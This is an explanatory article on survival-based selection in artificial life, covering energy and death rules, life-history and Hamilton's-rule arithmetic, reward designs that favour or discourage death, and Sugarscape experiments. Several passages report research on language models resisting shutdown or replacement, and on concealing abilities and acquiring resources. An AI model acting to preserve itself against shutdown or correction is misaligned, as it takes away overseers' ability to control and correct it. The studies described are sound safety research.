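# Survival-based selection and self-preservation in artificial life

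## How a survival-selection environment works

Artificial life research builds lifelike systems, mostly in software and sometimes in robots, to study how living things behave and evolve. Many of its experiments use a survival-selection environment, where agents that fail to obtain resources or avoid danger are removed, and the survivors produce the next generation or keep learning. An agent can be almost anything that senses and acts, such as a dot on a grid, a program that copies itself, a wheeled robot or a language model playing a character. Biologists use these environments to study predation and cooperation over thousands of generations, and engineers use them to develop programs that steer robots. They also bear on the question of whether an artificial intelligence with a history of having to survive will keep trying to survive when it no longer needs to.

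The idea of evolution inside a computer is about as old as the modern computer. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s worked out the logic of a machine that could build copies of itself and pass on some of its mutations. Von Neumann did not deal with energy or the gathering of raw materials. Survival worlds add energy, which an agent can run out of.

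### Energy, death and replacement

Each agent has a store of energy that its actions drain and that food or charging refills. The agent dies when its energy reaches zero. For example, Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulate prey that gain one unit of energy for each food item they eat. At each time step, the prey also lose a fixed amount for being alive and an amount proportional to the force of their movements.

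Food usually grows back in random places and at a limited rate, so agents compete for it even when they never meet. Some worlds require several resources. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), agents must collect water, energy and biomass. The total biomass stays constant and every body needs a fixed amount of it, so a parent must gather a surplus before it can reproduce. A dead agent's resources drop to the ground where it stood, so agents can get food by killing others.

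Besides starvation, designers usually include other causes of death, such as predators, attacks by neighbours, accumulated damage and old age. Kanagawa and Doya's animals die when their energy falls below zero. They also face a random risk of death at every step, which is higher for older animals and lower for those with more stored energy.

A world where agents die also needs a source of new agents, or it soon empties. In some worlds, an agent with enough energy reproduces immediately. In others, the experimenter copies the better performers between rounds or returns the same agent to the starting point.

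Offspring usually inherit their parent's controller, the program or neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. A neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), largely determine the network's output for a given input. Offspring typically receive the parent's weights with small random changes, which serve as mutations.

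### One forager, six time steps

In a hypothetical example, a forager on a grid has 7 units of energy. It uses 1 unit per time step to stay alive and 1 more for each square it moves. An item of food provides 8 units. At each step, the simulation first subtracts the energy used, then removes any agent at or below zero, and only then adds energy from food. An agent that ends a step with 18 units or more produces one offspring and transfers 7 of its units to it.

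| Step | What the forager does | Cost | Food | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 7 |
| 1 | Moves, finds nothing | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Moves, senses food in the next square | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Moves onto the food and eats | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Moves, finds nothing | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | Moves onto food and eats | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 6 | Moves onto food and eats | 2 | 8 | 19 |

At 19 units the forager reproduces. It keeps 12 units, and its offspring starts with 7 and a slightly altered copy of the controller. If the first item had been one square further on, the forager would have begun step 4 with 1 unit, fewer than the move required, and died on the square where the food lay. A forager that never moved would have lived longer, until step 7, but it would also have left no offspring. This suggests that living longer does not always lead to more offspring.

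The numbers are small for convenience. Kanagawa and Doya's prey gain 1 unit per food item and need roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce, so a parent there has eaten many more times before reproducing.

Suppose that half of a population has a controller that turns the agent towards any food its sensors detect, and the other half wanders. If each food-turner leaves on average 1.2 offspring that survive to reproduce, and each wanderer leaves 0.9, then after ten generations the food-turners outnumber the wanderers by (1.2 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰, or nearly 18 to 1. This change happens across lineages, each made up of an agent and its ancestors and descendants, without any individual learning anything.

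### Written and implicit fitness

Nobody scores the agents in the forager's world. The experimenter could instead have let each forager wander for 100 steps, counted the food it ate, and copied the ten best. That count would be a fitness function, a score written by the experimenter that decides which agents reproduce. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare this method to horse breeding, in which the breeder picks the fastest or smallest animals as parents. Their engineering example is a score for a legged robot based on how far it walks before it falls.

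Implicit fitness is reproductive success that follows from the rules of the world, without a hand-written score. Agents compete for food, space or computing time, and those that last long enough to copy themselves become more common. The biologist Thomas Ray, whom Taylor quotes, expected freely evolving creatures to find "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". A single project can use both a hand-written score and implicit fitness. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* uses a score only until the agents reproduce fast enough to replace those that die, after which there is "no fitness function except survival".

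Implicit fitness still involves design choices. Taylor reports that some researchers argue the programmer always fixes part of the reproductive process in advance. In the forager's world, the experimenter chose the threshold of 18 and the gift of 7. A threshold of 60 would favour hoarders, and with a gift of 1 every newborn would die in its first step. A conclusion from an experiment with implicit fitness therefore applies to one set of rules and may not hold under others. A written score that counts time alive raises a further problem, because it selects directly for agents that stay alive. Their appearance is then weak evidence that survival pressure has any wider effect.

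### Three sources of self-preserving behaviour

Self-preserving behaviour is any action that makes the agent's own continued operation more likely, whatever causes the action. Examples include the forager's turn towards food, a robot's return to its charger, and a language model's attempt to block its own shutdown. These actions can look alike even when they developed in quite different ways.

Selection across generations acts on inherited controllers. Agents that approach food or flee predators leave more copies, so these tendencies spread without any agent having to represent death or prefer life. Kanagawa and Doya point out that some tendencies have to be innate because an individual cannot learn from its own death.

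*Learning from a survival reward* changes the controller during an agent's life. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. With a survival reward, the agent is rewarded for staying alive or penalised for dying. The reward can also depend on the births and deaths of relatives. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward of +1 for every newborn and −1 for every death, weighted by how closely the genes of the newborn or dead agent match the learner's. A simulation can avoid the obstacle that Kanagawa and Doya describe because a dead agent, unlike a dead animal, can be restarted with its weights intact, so the penalty for one death shapes the next attempt.

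Selection and learning often operate together. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes evolution as the slow process that sets what an animal finds rewarding, and learning as the fast process that adapts its behaviour to those rewards within its lifetime. As the other agents evolve, the behaviour that leads to offspring changes, and an inherited reward may continue to reinforce behaviour that no longer does.

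*Dispositions absorbed from human text* occur only in language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing. These include science fiction about computers that refuse to be switched off and technical papers warning that real ones might. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study whether a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave as AIs do in its training text. They call the harmful case self-fulfilling misalignment. A model could resist shutdown for this reason even if its ancestors were never selected for survival and it was never rewarded for staying on. Developers train models further after this stage, often with reinforcement learning, so a finished model's behaviour has more than one source.

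Experimenters can separate these sources by removing them one at a time. They can switch off learning in an evolved agent and see what it does from birth, or delete the survival reward and retrain from scratch. The equivalent for a language model is to filter stories about AI out of the training text. This is far more expensive, and few outsiders can do it for a commercial system.

### Behaviour, instrument and goal

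Knowing where a behaviour came from does not tell us what, if anything, the agent is pursuing. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned objective, and adds that "self" does not imply consciousness. This definition is useful for measurement, but it leaves open whether the agent resists to keep existing or to achieve something else.

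A system shows instrumental self-preservation when it stays in operation because that helps it achieve something else. A parcel-delivery machine, for example, cannot deliver parcels while switched off. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) credits the early statements of this idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Omohundro described self-protection as a drive of goal-directed systems in 2008, and Bostrom argued in 2012 that advanced agents with many different aims would converge on it. A system has self-preservation as a goal when it values its own continuation for its own sake, and so pursues it by new means in new situations.

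Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes the difference as two quantities that an agent might maximise:

- survival as the objective: the expected sum of γᵗ · alive(t) over all time steps t, where alive(t) is 1 while the agent lives and 0 afterwards;
- survival as an instrument: the expected sum of γᵗ · r(t), where r(t) is the reward for some task.

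The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ at 0.9, an agent of the first type that lives forever collects 10 points, and one that dies after five steps collects about 4.1. An agent of the second type that dies loses only the task reward it would have earned later. If living agents earn reward steadily, both types will avoid the same dangers, which is why Altman holds that outward behaviour cannot reliably separate them.

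Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by changing the world so that they predict different actions. To test for more than a fixed habit, they can block the usual route to energy, for example by putting the forager's food behind a barrier or making energy available only through a lever. An agent with only a reflex will push against the barrier until it starves, while one that pursues energy more generally may find the lever. Finding the lever would still not show that the agent values its own survival, since it may want only the food.

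Researchers can test whether an agent values survival as a goal or only as a means to finish its task by making survival useless for the task. For example, an agent that stays on only for parcel deliveries has no reason to resist being switched off once the last parcel has arrived. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied this test to language models in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* by moving the shutdown order from the middle of a task to after its completion. If the models then stopped resisting, that would suggest they had resisted in order to finish the task. Any remaining resistance would need another explanation.

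Migliarini and colleagues instead show a model the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor, and ask it each time whether to make the switch. If the recommendation changes with the role, the figures alone cannot explain it. However, a model that has merely learned to argue for whichever role it is given would also change its recommendation.

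*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists forms of self-preservation that tests built around a sudden crisis leave out: concealing abilities, acquiring resources and taking preventive action over long periods. Open-ended tasks are another hard case, because they never finish and so survival never stops being useful.

### Entrenchment and transfer

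Entrenchment is the persistence of a behaviour after the pressure that produced it has gone or reversed. For example, the forager might keep approaching the green items it evolved to approach after food becomes unlimited or those items turn poisonous. How long this lasts is hard to interpret without knowing whether selection or learning is still running. A frozen controller keeps its habits because neither process can change them. If agents are still evolving, a harmful habit should fade once mutation supplies an alternative, while a harmless one may persist for a long time because nothing selects against it. The strongest evidence of entrenchment would be a behaviour that persists even though it now reduces its bearers' offspring or reward and alternatives are within reach. For language models, the equivalent test is whether tendencies from the early training text persist through later training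 that pushes against them.

Transfer occurs when a behaviour appears in situations unlike those in which it was selected or learned. A forager that avoids predators would show a great deal of transfer if it also avoided an off switch, which has no counterpart in its past, but none if it avoided a slightly faster predator. A related idea is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

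The two properties can occur separately. A reflex towards green squares might persist for thousands of generations without ever extending to anything that isn't green. A capable system with no stored disposition might still protect itself in many unfamiliar settings, by working out each time that shutdown would interrupt its task. Commenters on the Google DeepMind team's article disagree about how much this matters. One holds that a goal supplied in the instructions is much safer than one the system carries between settings, because the developer can also instruct the system to put shutdown first. Another replies that a system poses roughly the same risk if it rediscovers the value of staying on each session.

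### The question and the evidence

Several kinds of study bear on whether survival pressure reliably produces self-preservation that outlasts the conditions that selected it, and whether the same would hold for capable AI systems. Models with fixed rules can show what happens to a population whose members already seek food, but not how they came to seek it. Evolution experiments can show such behaviour arising, and reinforcement-learning games can show what agents do when a designer rewards them for surviving. Robot experiments test whether either result holds with real batteries and imperfect sensors. Language models are the closest of these to the AI systems that cause concern, but their training on human text could also explain nearly everything they do. The most direct evidence on persistence comes from studies that train or evolve agents under one set of conditions and then change those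 conditions. Extending any of these findings to more capable systems relies partly on theoretical argument.

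## When selection and reward favour staying alive

Selection favours survival to the extent that it leads to more descendants, and reward favours it to the extent that it increases the total reward an agent collects. In simple worlds, a few lines of arithmetic show when these pressures should produce agents that protect themselves.

### Breeding once and dying

A population's yearly growth rate is s + b, where s is the fraction of adults that survive the year and b is the number of surviving offspring per adult. A cautious type with s = 0.9 and b = 0.15 grows at 1.05, since 100 adults become 90 survivors and 15 newcomers after a year. A rival type breeds for one season and then dies, so s = 0, but each adult leaves 1.2 surviving offspring, so the type grows at 1.2. If the two start in equal numbers, the one-time breeders outnumber the cautious type by nearly 4 to 1 after ten years and by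 about 800 to 1 after fifty.

The cautious type leaves more offspring per lifetime. An adult with a 90% chance of surviving each year breeds ten times on average, which gives 1.5 surviving offspring against the rival's 1.2. The cautious type still loses because its offspring arrive slowly, and the rival's early offspring breed several times over in the meantime.

Biologists call breeding only once in a lifetime semelparity. Pacific salmon are the familiar example. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole calculated that an annual species would gain as much population growth from one extra offspring per litter as from becoming perennial (Hughes 2017, *Between semelparity and iteroparity*). *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), an ecology teaching exercise, gives the extreme example of a plant that leaves 11 offspring and dies, which grows in number as fast as one that leaves 10 every year and lives forever.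 Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of semelparity in only about 5,000 of the million named animal species, although by Cole's reasoning long-lived species should be rare.

Cole's calculation assumed that every newborn survives. In the main reply, *Life history consequences of natural selection* (1973), Charnov and Schaffer gave adults and young different survival rates. According to lecture notes from Brown University, their condition is that a one-time breeder has the advantage only if the number of extra young it bears exceeds adult survival divided by the survival of the young. The online chapter *Life history strategies* gives an example with adult survival of 0.8 and newborn survival of 0.001, where the one-time breeder would need 800 extra offspring to match the repeat breeder.

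The same condition can reverse the result in the example. Suppose one newborn in ten survives, so that the cautious type bears 1.5 young a year and the one-time breeder 12. The difference of 10.5 exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the one-time breeder wins. If only 8% of newborns survive, the one-time breeder needs more than 11 extra young, so it loses.

| Survival of the young | Growth rate, cautious type | Growth rate, one-time breeder |
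|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 8% every year | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 15% and 5% in alternate years | 1.047 | 1.039 |

In the last row the average survival of the young is still 10%, but the cautious type wins narrowly. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a bad year lowers the one-time breeders' long-run growth more than an equally good year raises it. A year in which no young survived would wipe out the one-time breeders, while the cautious type would lose a tenth of its adults. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez trace the idea that adult survival acts as insurance to an early model by Murphy. Steady environmental change in one direction can instead favour one-time breeding. Zeineddine and Jansen (2009), in *To Age, to Die*, found that traits evolve faster in populations closer to the one-time-breeding end, which helps them keep up with a changing environment.

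Crowding also matters, especially in artificial worlds, where a limited food supply usually caps the population. If crowding kills young and old in equal proportion, the ranking of the two types stays the same. If it kills only the young, the cautious type's numbers hold steady once crowding removes a third of the offspring that would otherwise survive (0.9 + 0.1 = 1), but the same crowding lowers the one-time breeder's growth rate to 0.8, so it dies out. An experimenter could therefore reverse which type evolves by changing only how the population cap works.

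The example also allows only two strategies. *Life History Trade-Offs* models those in between. An agent devotes a share E of its effort to breeding, which multiplies its maximum number of offspring by E and its maximum survival by 1 − Eᶻ, where z sets how soon survival starts to fall as breeding effort rises. With maxima of 1.2 and 0.9 and z = 2, the best choice is to put two-thirds of the effort into breeding. This gives 0.8 offspring and a survival rate of 0.5, for a growth rate of 1.3, which is higher than that of either original type. With z = 0.5, even a little breeding greatly reduces survival. Half effort then gives a growth rate of only 0.86, and the best choice is to put all effort into breeding once and then die.

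Comparisons between real species fit part of this theory. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that in species whose females breed only once, the comparisons support explanations based on poor survival after breeding, often because of dangerous migrations or harsh seasons. In species where only the males breed once, competition over mating seems to be the cause. In some small marsupials, every male in a population dies at the end of the mating period, when he is about eleven and a half months old.

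Selection also stops favouring survival once an agent has finished breeding. According to the Brown University notes, selection could not remove a gene that causes death at 80 unless individuals were still reproducing after that age. An agent that no longer breeds could still affect how many of its genes reach the next generation by helping its relatives.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives would spread. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, judged a gene by what happens to its copies, including copies in bodies other than the helper's. The argument takes four steps:

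1. An agent carrying the gene gives up C offspring that it would otherwise have had. A relative gains B offspring as a result.
2. The relative carries a copy of the same gene through shared ancestry with probability r, their relatedness.
3. The act therefore costs C offspring's worth of copies and gains r × B. The remaining share of the benefit goes to unrelated genes in the proportions the population already has, so it does not change which gene is spreading.
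4. The gene becomes more common if rB > C.

Relatedness is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose an agent that expects two more offspring can die to save three full siblings, each of whom would then leave two. The agent loses two offspring and its siblings gain six. Multiplied by relatedness, the gain is 3, which exceeds the loss, so a gene for dying in these circumstances spreads. If the three are cousins, the weighted gain is only 0.75 and the gene disappears. The agent would have to save at least nine cousins for the gene to spread. An agent that has finished breeding has no future offspring to lose, so selection favours any help that lets its relatives leave more.

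*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) defined a measure called inclusive fitness. It counts an individual's own offspring, excluding the effects of other individuals' help or harm, plus the individual's effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton concluded that species should evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". On this account, selection favours self-preservation only to the extent that it increases inclusive fitness.

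Relatedness in Hamilton's rule can be measured without a family tree. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives the rule from a general equation for evolutionary change. Let p be 1 if an agent carries the gene and 0 if it does not, and let q be the same for its partner. If the agent's number of offspring is a baseline − Cp + Bq, then the change in the gene's frequency is proportional to (rB − C) × Var(p). The term r is Cov(p, q) ÷ Var(p), which measures how much more likely carriers are than non-carriers to have partners with the gene. In a simulation, placing offspring next to their parents can be enough to make r positive. Hamilton similarly expected helping to be most common in species whose members stay close to where they were born.

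Researchers dispute how widely Hamilton's rule applies. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) notes that researchers generally agree the classical form works when costs and benefits simply add up. It can fail when they interact. For example, if two agents must hold a gate open for a third to escape, the benefit of helping (B) depends on whether another helper is there, so B has no single value. Van Veelen adds terms to the rule for such effects. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) points out that the extended rule describes selection more informatively but, like the standard statistical version, does not predict its outcome.

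Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, makes a similar criticism of that standard version. That version is always true because it restates the observed change in terms of r, B and C, but anyone with enough data to calculate those values could calculate the change directly. Birch still values it as a way to classify explanations, and recommends versions with stronger assumptions for prediction. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found the original rule's predictions accurate in experiments with evolving robots, even where several of the rule's assumptions failed. A designer who knows the costs, benefits and relatedness in advance can use the rule to forecast when agents should evolve to die for others.

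### When reward makes death attractive

An agent trained by reinforcement learning gains nothing from having descendants unless the designer rewards it for them. Suppose it receives a constant reward R at each step while alive and nothing after death. With the discount factor γ, the value of living forever is

R + γR + γ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 per step gives an agent that never dies a total discounted reward of 100, and a reward of −1 per step gives it −100. Death yields 0 from then on in both cases, so the first agent should avoid death and the second should seek it, even if their worlds are otherwise identical.

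Designers often give an agent a small penalty per step so that it finishes quickly, but this can make dying the better option. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, the exit from a maze is 200 steps away and gives a reward of 50, and there is a pit beside the starting point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking to the exit has a return of about −80. Stepping into the pit has a return of −1 and ends the episode, so a well-trained agent jumps in. An added penalty of 100 for dying would correct this.

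Adding the same constant to every reward, or subtracting it, can change what an agent prefers if the agent can die, because an agent that lives longer receives the constant more often. If agents could not die, the constant would affect every course of action equally and leave their preferences unchanged.

An agent whose rewards are all positive may still risk death for a larger reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example where a safe action yields a reward of 1 per step and a dangerous one yields 2 but has a 1/2 chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If rewards halve in value at each step, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3. But if the chance of death falls to 0.3, the dangerous action is worth about 1.08. An agent that maximises reward perfectly would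 then choose it every time and die, on average, on its third or fourth attempt. A higher discount factor gives future rewards more weight, which makes the agent more careful.

### The result for ideal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this result for idealised agents in a very broad class of environments in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer can run it exactly. The probabilities AIXI assigns to all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the chance of death, after which the agent neither observes nor acts. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at that step.

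Martin and colleagues show that, for an agent maximising expected reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever. They consider an agent that has bounded rewards, knows the true environment and always has at least one action whose value is not zero. If its rewards are never negative, it will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If they are always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the reward for death stays at zero. The result for non-negative rewards is a formal result similar to Omohundro's argument that most goals make survival useful.

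The theorem about avoiding death covers only certain death, so it is consistent with the previous example of the gambler. It also depends on how one interprets the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter, who co-wrote both papers, know of no strong argument that this probability usually matches a real chance of death. It may instead reflect the agent's ignorance of what comes next. A cautious agent could handle that ignorance by assuming the worst possible continuation. If zero is the lowest possible reward, this assumption gives the same values as the death interpretation. If all rewards are negative, the agent would expect the lowest reward forever and would have no reason to seek death.

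An ideal agent that has to learn about its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of dying, because it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it thinks two worlds are equally likely, one with a 10% risk of death per step and one that is safe but otherwise identical. After it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls from 50% to about 11%, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it follows tends to zero in this way. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. Reinforcement-learning agents that restart after dying avoid this bias.

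Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve safety, because an agent that sought its own death would shut itself down once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end itself.

### What the calculations leave open

These calculations don't identify the goal or habit inside an agent that produces the favoured behaviour. Consider three controllers for the forager in the earlier example. One turns towards anything green, another looks for food when its energy is low, and a third predicts that it will starve and plans to prevent it. In a world where food is always green and the agent must eat constantly, all three may eat equally often and leave equally many offspring. Selection then doesn't favour the planner over the other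 two, and if planning uses extra energy, selection favours the reflex of turning towards green.

Training with rewards leaves the same ambiguity. An agent penalised for falling into red pits may learn to avoid pits, the colour red or anything that would end its rewards. Martin and colleagues note that even their ideal agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it, because the way the agent adds up rewards gives death a value of zero.

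Which controller appears depends on factors outside the formulas, such as how easily mutation or learning can reach each one and how varied the world is. A world where food changes colour would eliminate the green-seeking reflex but might leave the other two.

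## Sugarscape and what fixed-rule agents can show

In the simplest survival-selection environments, the experimenter writes one set of behaviour rules and every agent follows it for life. The best-known example is Sugarscape, a simulated landscape where agents gather sugar and die when they run out of it. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced it in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies* to study how inequality, trade and war could arise among individuals who follow a few simple rules.

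### The landscape and the movement rule

The usual landscape is a grid of 50 by 50 squares, and an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Each square has a fixed maximum amount of sugar, from 0 in the desert to 4 on two peaks separated by a valley. Eaten sugar grows back at one unit per time step.

JuliaDynamics' *Sugarscape*, a modern version of the model, uses the book's settings for studying wealth. Each of its 250 initial agents starts with 5 to 25 units of sugar, burns 1 to 4 units per step (its metabolism), sees 1 to 6 squares in each direction (its vision), and has a maximum age of 60 to 100 steps. The program draws these values at random.

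At each step, the agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent does four things:

1. It looks north, south, east and west as far as its vision allows. It cannot see diagonally.
2. It finds the free squares with the most sugar, counting its own, and picks the nearest.
3. It moves there and collects all the sugar.
4. It burns sugar equal to its metabolism, and dies if it has none left.

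Suppose an agent has a vision of 3, a metabolism of 3 and only 2 units of sugar. Its own square holds 1 unit, and it sees these amounts around it:

| Direction | 1 square away | 2 squares away | 3 squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 2 | 4 (occupied) |
| East | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| South | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| West | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Another agent occupies the richest square. Two free squares hold 3 units each, so the agent moves to the nearer one, two squares east. It collects 3 units, burns 3 and still has the 2 it started with. If no free square in view had held more than 1 unit, it would have ended the step with at most 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 and died.

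The agent would have made the same move with 200 units in store, because the rule ignores its reserves and its risk of starving. An agent can die as a result. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a guide to a teaching version of the model, describes what happens when every square refills completely in one step. An agent then stays on its square unless it can see a richer one. With a metabolism of 3, an agent in the middle of a wide band of 2-unit squares loses 1 unit per step until it starves, even if richer land lies just out of sight. When sugar regrows more slowly, the agent's square is nearly empty after each meal, so it moves, and many more agents find the peaks.

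Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023) rebuilt the whole model in *Replacing Sugarscape* and described the agents' sole aim as living as long as possible. An agent that really had this aim would have reason to leave the band and explore.

### Which agents survive

In Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, a textbook version of the book's first experiments, a population of 400 falls to about 250, which is the carrying capacity, or the number of agents the environment can support over time. Agents with short vision or high metabolism starve first. An agent with a vision of 1 can choose among 4 squares besides its own, while one with a vision of 6 can choose among 24. In the version included with the modelling program NetLogo, average vision rises and average metabolism falls as the population settles, simply because agents with shorter vision or higher metabolism die.

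When reproduction is switched on, survivors can also pass on their traits. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015) translates the book's rules into a formal language. Two neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if both are of fertile age, both have at least as much sugar as they started life with, and one of them has an empty square beside it. Each parent gives up half of its starting sugar. The child inherits its vision and its metabolism each from a randomly chosen parent. The rule includes no mutation, so no descendant can see further than the founder with the longest vision.

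In Kehoe's version, a child also inherits one parent's maximum age. But fertility ends by age 60, and with the usual settings every agent's maximum age is at least 60, so selection does not directly favour a longer life.

An optional inheritance rule divides a dead agent's sugar equally among its living children. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science found that this slows selection, because agents with poor vision or a high metabolism can live on inherited sugar long enough to pass on those traits.

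Reproduction can also make the population unstable. When Epstein and Axtell shortened the fertile period by 10 steps, the population swung wildly for many generations before it settled. Kremer-Herman and Gupta reproduced this effect and traced it to the starting conditions. The founders reach fertile age at about the same time, which causes a boom, and then die of old age between steps 60 and 100. But the large swings did not appear in 4 of 20 further runs with different random starts. According to Brookings' page on *Growing Artificial Societies*, a population can become so sparse that birth rates fall and it crashes, or so large that it ruins its environment.

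Trade matters for survival once the landscape has a second resource, spice, that agents also need. An agent with plenty of sugar may die for lack of spice while its neighbour has the opposite problem. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's version supports about 115 agents without trade and 130 with it. In a harsher set-up with reproduction but no trade, about four in five populations crash after one generation and usually die out. With trade, about four in five still come close to extinction but recover.

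The size of this benefit is uncertain. Epstein and Axtell reported that trade and lending raised carrying capacity by 10% to 25%, and the Centre found an increase of 13%. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found an average increase of only about 3%, and a few of their runs supported slightly fewer agents. They suspect that Epstein and Axtell's book left out some of the model's settings.

Other gaps in the book make exact figures hard to reproduce. Epstein and Axtell described their landscape only in words and a picture, according to an American University course page. Kehoe adds that the results depend on whether agents act one at a time or all at once. OpenABM's *SugarscapeCW*, another reconstruction, produces patterns similar to the book's in most experiments, but not always the same numbers.

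### Wealth inequality

To study wealth, Epstein and Axtell kept the population constant by replacing each dead agent with a random newcomer. The agents' holdings started out evenly spread, but after a while a few agents had far more sugar than the rest.

The Gini coefficient measures this kind of inequality on a scale from 0, where every agent has the same amount, to nearly 1, where one agent in a large population has everything. It is based on a curve that plots the share of all sugar held by the poorest 10% of agents, the poorest 20% and so on. If L is the area under that curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2L. For four agents with 1, 2, 3 and 14 units of sugar, L is 0.25 and the Gini coefficient is 0.5. The coefficient starts at about 0.23, when agents hold 5 to 25 units each, and rises as wealth becomes concentrated.

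*Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* (2021) removed differences in vision, metabolism and birthplace by giving identical agents a landscape where every square had the same capacity. Wealth still became very unequal, and some populations died out. Chance differences in where and when agents find food are therefore enough to produce inequality.

### Combat

Combat requires tribes. Each agent carries a string of 0s and 1s, and belongs to the Blue tribe if it has more 0s and to the Red tribe if it has more 1s. Neighbours can change each other's digits, so a tribe can lose members by conversion as well as by killing. With combat switched on, an agent chooses its move as follows:

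1. It looks in the four directions as far as its vision allows.
2. It rules out squares occupied by its own tribe.
3. It rules out squares occupied by members of another tribe who are richer than it is.
4. It values each remaining square at the sugar there plus, if someone occupies it, that agent's sugar up to a fixed cap.
5. It rules out squares where it would be open to retaliation.
6. It moves to the most valuable square left, or the nearest of them if several tie, and collects the reward. Any occupant dies.

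The book does not fully define retaliation. In Kehoe's interpretation, an attack is too risky if another enemy within range of the new square would still be richer than the attacker after the attacker took its reward. The book also does not specify what an agent should do when every square is too risky, and Kehoe makes it stay where it is.

The cap affects both the reward for killing and the danger of retaliation. Suppose an attacker with 20 units considers killing a victim who has 12 units and stands on a square with 2. With a cap of 2, the attacker would gain 4 units and have 24, so a nearby enemy with 30 deters it. Without a cap, it would gain 14 and have 34, so the same enemy no longer deters it. If the attacker did kill the victim under the cap, the victim's other 10 units would be lost, and the population would lose some of its food reserves as well as an agent.

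According to a George Mason University summary of the book, two tribes form on the separate sugar peaks, spread into the lowlands and fight there. No rule requires agents to form groups, but Kremer-Herman and Gupta observed that agents with similar strings may stay together, which protects them from attack, and that these groups may pick off isolated members of other tribes.

In *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski (2025) tested how much killing a population can withstand. They ran each set-up from 200 random starts for 5,000 steps, with reproduction, trade, lending and disease switched on. In some populations of ordinary, greedy agents, each agent received a free unit of sugar and a free unit of spice at every step. In the cooperative populations, agents chose moves by adding up the effects on everyone concerned. The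 table shows how many of the 200 populations in each set-up died out.

| Tribes | Cap on loot | Greedy | Greedy with free food | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Raising the cap by one unit more than doubled extinctions among greedy agents with three tribes. Free food prevented most extinctions at the lower cap but far fewer at the higher one, which suggests that hunger alone does not explain the losses. Comparing greedy and cooperative agents is less informative about how cooperation might arise, because the researchers wrote both decision rules.

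### What the designers put in

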